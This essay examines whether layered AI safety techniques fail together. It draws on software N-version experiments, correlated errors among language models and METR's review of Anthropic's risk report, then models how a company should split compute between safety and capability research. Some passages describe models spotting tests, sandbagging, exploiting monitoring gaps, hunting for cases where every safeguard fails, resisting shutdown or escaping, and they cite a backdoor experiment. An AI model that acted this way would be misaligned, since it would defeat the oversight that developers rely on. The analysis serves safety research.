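RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them. Developers are likely to combine these techniques because they are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training, but each would add little to the protection the others provide. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

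Representation engineering and Scientist AI overlap least, with no shared weaknesses even if both unclear entries for Scientist AI turn out to be weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only the problem of generalisation. Dung and Mai are particularly interested in that pair because it would probably cost developers less than Scientist AI.

Some of the table's entries are doubtful even by the paper's own reasoning. The text says that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists the technique as free of both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and looks much less promising. The text also counts extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, while the table marks it "unclear".

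Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation would be very risky. They want the leading AI companies to find out whether they can add debate to ordinary training, with representation engineering on top. They expect private companies to avoid Scientist AI for fear of falling behind, so they suggest that publicly funded programmes pursue it. They also recommend more research on how systems generalise from safety training, and political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety.

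They advise that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing techniques. Developers could also keep some techniques in reserve. For instance, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, it would help to have another training method ready that made this less likely.

This analysis rests entirely on argument, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Nobody measured how often any two techniques failed together. A "yes" in the table doesn't show how likely the condition is or how often the technique fails under that condition.

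A column of "yes" entries in the table shows that the techniques share a failure mode, but not how often they all fail together. Suppose ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and are all vulnerable to the same condition. If the condition occurs 10 percent of the time and always defeats all ten, they fail together 10 percent of the time. Now suppose the condition occurs 20 percent of the time and gives each technique an independent 30 percent chance of failing, compared with 5 percent otherwise. Each technique still fails 10 percent of the time overall, but all ten fail together only about once in 850,000 cases.

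### Mistakes in separately written programs

Engineers had the same problem with ordinary software decades earlier. Duplicate hardware works well when parts wear out independently, but software doesn't wear out, so its faults are design mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* argues that redundancy helps only to the extent that these mistakes cause independent failures. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Its reliability was usually calculated by assuming that people who work independently make independent mistakes.

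Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

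The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed in 1,255 of the cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. Three or more failed in 704 cases, when fewer than one was expected, and eight failed at once in two cases.

Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared failures, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

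About half of the faults involved more than one program. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Another is that ordinary testing catches unusual mistakes more easily and leaves the common ones. If testing has the same effect in AI safety, developers who test and improve each method separately may remove many individual faults but leave the shared ones.

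Their counts also let us calculate how much a second or third program would have helped. The next table gives the average number of failures per million cases across every possible group of programs.

| Programs in the group | All failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

Adding a second program made complete failure about 54 times rarer, and adding a third made it another 12 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, each addition would have made it about 2,000 times rarer. According to a University of Washington course slide on the experiment, extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. That seems too pessimistic, since a 54-fold improvement is large by most standards.

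Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, but thought that engineers should hold off using N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating its methods and findings in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

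For AI safety, the larger limitation is that the million cases were random. An AI system trying to get past its safeguards would look for situations in which all of them fail. A shared weakness that random testing finds once in a million cases could therefore make all the safeguards fail far more often.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing multiple versions of the same program, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Developers also use language models to judge and monitor other models. A second model adds much protection only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

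In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
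| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Buying models from different companies may not help much. On Helm, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more there, as two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. But on Hugging Face, sharing a company or a basic design had a somewhat larger effect than accuracy. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Goel and others that found more capable models make more similar mistakes. Today's models are more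 capable than the ones in either study, so their errors may overlap even more, though these data can't confirm it.

When both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error. The 60 percent figure is not the chance that both are wrong. If both are wrong on 10 percent of questions, for example, a comparison would reveal a problem on 4 percent of all questions and miss it on 6 percent.

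Shared errors also distort the results when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers in place of the correct ones. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company. Judges also marked down models more accurate than themselves. Training methods that use AI feedback could likewise reward mistakes that the judge shares.

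In another test, 20 simulated employers each used a randomly chosen model to select the best quarter of job applicants to interview. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview, but about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so part of the overlap in rejections reflects good judgement.

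None of these experiments involved a safety method. Two models that get the same history question wrong might still detect different signs of trouble when monitoring an AI agent. The results are most relevant to developers whose safeguards consist largely of language models checking one another, and less relevant where one safeguard is a human reviewer or a strict limit on what the system can access.

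### When limited capability is the main protection

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives several reasons to think that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It argues that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities. It also argues that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, would very likely have been noticed if it were severe and present across many situations, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent catastrophic harm from narrower misalignment.

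In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

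Limited capability may be the most reliable safeguard, but it weakens as models improve. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model is misaligned and gets past its other safeguards, and a 1 percent chance that it could then cause a catastrophe. The risk is 0.02 percent. If a later model has a 50 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1 percent, even though the other safeguards work as well as before. If its greater capability also makes it twice as likely to get past them, the risk is 2 percent.

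Several layers could also weaken at once if models recognise when they are being tested. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes the concern in Anthropic's report that its models may do this more often than researchers believe. Good behaviour in a test would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, and one that understands how people oversee it might be better able to exploit gaps in the monitoring. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic but acknowledges that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect.

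An outside review is another layer of protection, but it can fail for the same reason as the work it checks. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could easily have missed a problem the company had missed. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. METR says the publication process did not change its conclusions, and it expects different terms for future reviews.

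### Why overlapping safeguards can still help

Supporters of defence in depth can accept all of this evidence and still want several safeguards. In the example with a common cause, adding a second safeguard reduced the chance of harm from 10 percent to 1.8 percent. The benefit of a second version was even larger among the separately written programs. Partial overlap means that the failure rates should not be multiplied together, but it does not justify relying on a single method.

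It does affect which improvement a developer should make next. Suppose the developer has three of the safeguards from the first example.

| Change | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07% |
| Add seven more safeguards of the same kind | 1.00% |
| Halve the common cause, with each safeguard still failing 10% of the time | 0.59% |
| Add one safeguard that fails half the time but is independent of the others | 0.54% |

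The last safeguard does more good than seven others that share the common cause of failure, even though it fails five times as often as they do and would look like a poor choice if judged alone. For the same reason, a funder may prefer an approach with different assumptions. This also supports Dung and Mai's advice to look for unusual weaknesses.

Developers can also benefit from disagreement between safeguards without knowing which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected part of the flight controls, and backup procedures let the aircraft land safely. An AI developer could similarly pause a task when two monitors disagree. This helps only if pausing is safe and the monitors don't both make the same mistake.

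Extra layers can do harm if people use them to justify lower standards. Some supporters of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. If the versions shared many faults, this approach would have saved money but made the system less safe.

### How to measure joint failure

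To find out how often safeguards fail together, a developer has to run all of them on the same cases, even when an earlier one has already caught the problem, and record every result. Otherwise the developer learns only which safeguard acted first, not whether the others would have worked.

A common cause of failure can be much easier to detect when more than two safeguards are compared at a time. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time. In 1,000 test cases, any two should fail together about 10 times if they are independent, and about 18 times if a common cause makes all three fail in 1 percent of cases. Chance could partly hide that difference. All three should fail together about once if they are independent and about 11 times with the common cause.

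Testing can rule out a common cause that often makes safeguards fail together, but it can't confirm the very low joint failure rates that come from multiplying the safeguards' individual rates. If a set of safeguards never fails together in 300 representative cases, a developer can be about 95 percent confident that the true joint failure rate is below 1 percent. To be equally confident that it is below one in ten billion, the developer would need about 30 billion such cases. For this reason, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when software has to be extremely reliable.

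A developer can learn more from each test by deliberately creating a suspected common cause of failure. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others gave a language model a hidden tendency to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour, and practice against difficult prompts could all fail to remove the tendency, even in combination. This experiment comes closer to measuring joint failure than anything in Dung and Mai's table, but the researchers created the flaw themselves, and flaws that arise in ordinary training might be easier or harder to remove.

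People should check at least a sample of the results by hand, because a language model used to identify failures may miss the same ones as the safeguards it is grading. Kim and colleagues recommend using known correct answers to adjust for this, separately for each pair of judge and model.

A model that recognises tests could still behave differently in all of these experiments, so developers could also learn from ordinary use. Whenever one safeguard stopped a harmful action, they could run the record of that action through the others to see which would also have caught it. Cases that only one safeguard caught would be especially useful because they show where the system had no backup. This method would not reveal harmful actions that every safeguard missed, so developers would also need to investigate harms discovered in other ways.

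## Dividing resources between safety and capability research

If limited capability is the main reason today's models are safe, each advance removes some of that protection, and safety research has to replace it. But safety and capability research compete for the same chips and many of the same people, so every company that builds advanced AI has to decide how to divide them.

Some people think capability research deserves a large share of resources even if the only goal is to avoid a catastrophe. Safety researchers may need strong models to study, and advanced AI may help with other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so capability research would be partly a hedge. Opponents reply that it creates most of the risk it is meant to offset.

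### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

In 2023 Anthropic said that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on the most advanced models. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, including AI debate, work only on large models, and researchers need to see how well each method works as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from experiments on them.

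Anthropic admitted that research done for safety could bring dangerous systems closer, which creates a difficult trade-off. It generally didn't publish its capability research. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Critics pointed out that the gap had narrowed but not closed, so Claude may still have been ahead of the public systems when it came out. They thought Anthropic and OpenAI were already pushing each other to go faster, and that secrecy about methods does little to prevent this if the products alarm competitors. Some still gave Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, when it could have attracted a lot of attention and investment.

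The argument shows that safety researchers need access to strong models, but not that a safety-minded company has to build them, since researchers could in principle study another developer's models. It also doesn't establish how much capability research is enough. A company could train one strong model and then use most of its computing power to study it.

### Safety work that speeds up capability

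Some projects advance both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models better behaved, but people also prefer clever answers, so it makes models more useful and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges a long-running debate about whether this technique was "really" safety research, and believes it was.

Other safety researchers want to judge each project by how much it improves safety relative to capability. They give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model must recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, so a team can make apparent progress on safety just by building a better classifier. But if the trend holds, even a perfect classifier would score only about 88 on anomaly detection, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. To do better, researchers need methods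 that improve detection by more than better classification alone would.

The same researchers divide truthfulness into having accurate beliefs, which they class as a capability, and reporting beliefs honestly and with the right degree of confidence, which they class as safety. Work on making models resist deliberately misleading inputs has almost never improved their accuracy on ordinary inputs. On this view, safety researchers have plenty to do without advancing capability, although some capability progress might one day be worth accepting if safety research could not continue otherwise.

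Anthropic could reply that lessons from today's models may not carry over to much stronger ones. The results of the timing models below depend heavily on how much these lessons carry over and how much easier safety research becomes as AI models improve.

### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Another argument for capability research comes from the economics of growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which every level of technology has its own hazard, the probability per year of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. In this model, faster progress lowers the risk by shortening the time a society spends at each dangerous level. If a dangerous stage has a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 39 percent if the stage lasts 50 years and 22 percent if it lasts 25. Stopping technological progress doesn't help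 in the long run, because any constant hazard above zero eventually leads to a catastrophe.

This applies to risks that build up over time. Other risks come from the advance itself, such as an experiment that might go wrong. Faster progress means doing the experiment sooner, which doesn't change its chance of going wrong unless running several experiments at once makes each one more or less dangerous.

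Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that as people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they will give up more of their income for safety. The hazard may then rise before it falls, like pollution in some countries as they develop, and growth brings the safer period closer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the trade-off in an earlier model by Aschenbrenner as a higher risk each year but fewer risky years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the hazard may not fall if people fail to coordinate. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

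The simple result does not support moving money from safety to capability research, because it requires every technology that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can happen otherwise. Suppose protection improves on a fixed schedule, so that after t years it has divided the hazard by (1 + t)², while dangerous technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all future years and civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If dangerous technology speeds up and k rises to 1.5, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Speeding up capability research while safety research stays at its old pace looks more like this example than like speeding up every technology together.

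In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means deliberately slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses this idea but also argues that a superintelligent AI with the right goals would probably help people survive other risky technologies, such as synthetic biology, so delaying it would also delay that help.

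A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year today and 39 percent for crossing the peak. A society could then stagnate for about 500 years before its cumulative risk reached 39 percent. If it still had to cross the peak afterwards, it would have gained only time. But if it used even a few decades of that time to make the crossing safer, the delay could easily be worthwhile.

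### A company with three uses for its computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies these ideas to a single AI company. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Throughout, the company puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

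Capability advances at a pace of:

pace = research productivity × √(capability share × total computing power)

The pace scales with the square root of the capability share, so halving the share reduces the pace to 71 percent of what it was. Research productivity rises tenfold over the period because stronger models speed up the research. Halving the share delays the end by only 4.1 months, because the company has more computing power when it reaches the later stages.

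The hazard has two parts. A model in use can cause harm in any month, and training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. Both dangers grow with capability, and safety knowledge, written S, reduces both by the same proportion:

hazard = (risk per month + risk per step × pace) × e^(−S)

If capability research slows, AI spends more months at each level. Each extra month adds risk, but the total risk from the steps between levels is unchanged. Safety researchers also get more time before each step.

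Safety knowledge grows each month by:

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%))

When safety research gets its usual 5 percent share of computing power, a month of learning reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, since the company also learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to computing power, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning overall by only about a fifth.

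If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

A regulator tries to minimize this probability within two limits. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might then overtake the company.

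The value of services also grows with the square root of computing power, so customers can give up about 22 percent of their computing power and lose only 11.5 percent of the value. That is enough to raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. The table shows what happens if capability research keeps its 50 percent.

| Policy | Safety share | Customers' share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
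| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Constant increase in safety | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | The remainder | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under all three policies with extra safety research, and none of the policies delays capability. Spending early helps because the knowledge gained reduces all later hazard. Customers also lose less by giving up a share early, when the company has less computing power and weaker models. In growth models, it is usually best to spend more on safety later, when people are richer. Gan's result differs partly because the danger ends after 18 months, so knowledge gained near the end can reduce little of the hazard.

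If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage policy reduces it to about 14 percent.

These reductions follow from assumed risks. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent. In the AI Futures Project's example, 40 percent is the risk under a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed that this policy was equivalent to a year's pause. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends after the 18 months. In one variation where it continues, a constant split within the same limit on lost services leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

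### Who should give up the computing power

The company could also take the extra computing power from capability research. In the main case, a percentage point taken from capability research reduces the hazard 25 percent more than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each advance. But the shift delays the end of the period by about three days, so customers have to wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will free up.

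So the better source of computing power for extra safety research depends on how much customers can use once capability research is finished and its share is released. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5 percent of all computing power. If customers can use more than that, the power for extra safety research should come from their share. If they can't, Gan concludes that it should come from capability research as well. Customers could use up to 95 percent if everything except safety research's share went to them, and would stay at 45 percent if none of the released power suited their needs.

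The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises above 100 percent if customers may lose 34.5 percent of their services instead of 11.5 percent, or if extra services lose value faster than the square root implies. In either case, it is better to take the resources from capability research, however much of the released power customers can use. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as assumed, the threshold falls to 38.2 percent, and the resources should come from customers' services even if customers can't use any of the released power.

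In the main case, though, the best twelve-stage policy that also slows capability research is less than one percentage point safer than the best one that doesn't. Starting safety work early matters far more. Slowing capability research helps more if the company already uses most of its computing power for it. If that share is 65 percent and customers can't use the computing power that is freed, slowing the research reduces the risk by a further 8.5 percentage points.

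### What companies spend now

Anthropic's 2026 filing for its share sale gives figures on its computing spending. According to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of that spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent in the first half of 2026 therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

In the model, the computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research whenever capability research uses more than 64 percent of the total, regardless of what customers can use later. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should free up computing power for extra safety research by slowing capability research. That may be right, but the 73 percent figure used for capability research also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true share could be below 64 percent.

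Anthropic also used rough labels for each job to estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. If that week was typical, less than 6 percent of all the company's computing power went to safety, because some of the total was used to serve customers. Gan's model assumes 5 percent.

Gan also cites outside estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its computing spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. These estimates do not separate safety research from capability research either. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to work on controlling superintelligent AI. In 2024 a group of leading researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These two figures are hard to compare because one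 is a share of a fixed stock of computing power and the other is a share of a budget.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to monitoring their models and having auditors check the controls, but it doesn't set any minimum for safety research.

### Promising both low risk and little delay

The productivity of safety research is the least well-known number in the model. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this number. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the risk from each leading company at, for example, 1 percent a month. A regulator may also want to promise that no advance will arrive more than a year late. Gan tests both promises together, with a cap of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

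Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from having the final model in use would be 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research, and that research was as productive as in the main case, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. So if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

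One policy comes fairly close to that minimum. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and then restarts capability research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of the total, instead of half, to advance at the original pace. The rest stays with safety research.

This policy works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, and at that level it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. But customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of preparation would be enough and the loss could fall to 4.1 percent. Better evidence about productivity would therefore help both customers and the regulator.

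Gan also compares different dates for a one-year pause in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety research. The comparison helps test Anthropic's argument because the table accounts for safety research becoming more productive as models improve, and for early lessons applying less well to later models. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
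|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | 50% | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | 50% | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even if strong models make safety research three times as productive, waiting for them helps noticeably only if much of the earlier knowledge also becomes useless, and then only by about 3 percentage points. But Anthropic's strongest claim is that researchers can't study some problems at all until models are close to human ability. If that is true, productivity on those problems rises from zero, and a late pause would look much better.

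In the main case, a pause with the usual safety share also increases the risk if it begins after about month 15.9. By then, the existing model is already dangerous, and little of the later risk remains for new knowledge to reduce.

### Growth, longer lives and races

Bostrom, the economist Charles Jones, and a group of researchers who study competition between companies have analyzed the same decision with different stakes. Much of their disagreement comes from what they count as a gain and who they think is making the decision.

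Jones (2024) asked how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. In slides summarising the results, Jones (2025) gives 33 percent for people who value every doubling of consumption equally, and 2 percent or less for people whose gains from extra consumption diminish faster. These people are already fairly rich, so buying more adds little to their lives compared with having more years to enjoy what they have.

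If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even quite risk-averse people would accept a risk of about 25 percent. Jones reasons that people don't care whether they die of cancer or because of AI, so only their total risk of death matters. This reasoning applies the portfolio approach to an individual's life because it weighs the risk AI adds against the risk from disease that it reduces.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) weighs consumption against safety spending. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 percent of national income each year. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality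 risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In his full model, he finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year is worthwhile in most cases, even if future generations are given no weight. The right amount depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured for AI.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the risk from superintelligence against the deaths that would occur while waiting for it. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds. Under these assumptions, developing it immediately increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If it raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

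That calculation compares developing superintelligence now with never developing it. Waiting for safer systems can be better than either. Suppose the risk today is 20 percent, safety work reduces it by a fifth each year, and 2.5 percent of people die each year of other causes. In the first year, the chance of surviving the launch rises from 80 to 84 percent, a relative improvement of 5 percent, which outweighs the deaths. In the fourth year, the improvement is only 2.3 percent, less than the 2.5 percent who die, so the best time to launch is after three years.

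Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the real system exists, when researchers can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan's main case favours an early pause because it assumes a month of safety research is as productive at the start as at the end, while Bostrom assumes a burst of progress at the end. Bostrom also assumes that people can study the system for a while without releasing it. If it could escape during that time, a pause at the end would be much less attractive.

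Bostrom counts only people alive now. He notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

Jones and Bostrom imagine one decision-maker choosing for everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies that each decide how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Each wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence, which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In this model, when the same total resources are divided among more companies, more goes into speed and the risk rises.

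Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects success to do more harm than good. Suppose the first company to succeed gains 50 if there is no catastrophe, every company loses 100 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40 to a company. But if a rival would otherwise win, staying out is worth −60, so the company races. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that this could explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions.

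Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but reduces the risk in some markets and increases it in others. When there are few companies, extra resources may let them put more into safety. These results depend on the assumptions that the winner gets a very large prize and that a catastrophe would hurt everyone, including companies that stayed out.

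### Where the comparison with a portfolio fails

Capability research and safety research each affect how valuable the other is, whereas an investor who buys a few shares in a company doesn't affect how well the company does.

Suppose a safety project removes 10 percent of all later hazard but also brings every later advance forward by a month. In Gan's main case, a month of ordinary safety learning removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. The field loses that month, so the net reduction is only about 2 percent. If the project brings the advances forward by two months, later hazard rises by about 7 percent. These figures leave out the benefit of spending less time at each dangerous level, but they show why a project's own safety results aren't enough to judge it.

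Gan considered a regulator who has to fix the split between safety and capability research in advance. That regulator could end up with a risk 5.9 percentage points higher than one who knew how safety research works. Knowing whether safety research also speeds up capability would remove that difference, but knowing only whether safety research is unusually unproductive would leave the worst case unchanged. Capability gains from safety work reduce what customers lose, so an informed regulator could allocate more to safety research for the same loss to customers.

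Rivals also respond to how a company divides its resources, whereas shares don't respond to how an investor divides a portfolio. Suppose a careful company has a 60 percent chance of being first, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if it is first and 20 percent if its rival is. The total risk is 11 percent. If the careful company moves resources to safety, its own risk might fall to 2 percent and its chance of being first to 40 percent. The total risk then rises to 12.8 percent. But if the rival responds by becoming more careful too, and cuts its own risk to 15 percent, the total falls to 9.8 percent.

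Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if a company can credibly commit to caution, and UChicago News reports that a public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. Gan's models can't show whether competitors would slow down, because they include a fixed limit on delay instead of a rival.

An investor bears their own losses, but the owners and customers of an AI company receive much of the gain from faster progress. Everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe, including people who never use the company's products. The best date for superintelligence also differs among people who would all benefit from it. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more reason to want it soon, while young and healthy people lose less by waiting for a safer version. Adding up everyone's gains and losses may show that a trade is good overall, but it can't show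 that those who bear the risk would agree to it.

### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

The easiest missing information to collect is how companies use their computing power. Gan would need separate figures for research, serving customers and idle capacity, along with a record of how capability advances. A company could label each computing job as capability research, safety research, both or neither, and have an outside auditor check a sample. One week of rough labels isn't enough to show whether safety's share is rising, especially if companies can count capability research as safety work.

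Researchers could test Anthropic's argument by trying the same safety methods on a series of models, from weak to strong. They could measure how much faster they solve problems on the strong models and how many earlier solutions still work on them. These measurements correspond to the first two columns of the table on when to pause. Researchers could also report how each new method affects general ability, as the critics of dual-purpose safety work recommend.

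The productivity of safety research is harder to measure, because it depends on how much the research reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. Independent assessors could estimate a model's risk before and after a safety programme, without knowing which version was which. The assessors might all make the same mistakes, but a regulator could at least see whether the programme made a difference that outsiders could detect.

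Researchers could study how competitors respond when a company delays a model or moves computing power to safety research. They would need to know the competitors' plans beforehand, since a competitor that releases a model the following month may have already intended to do so.
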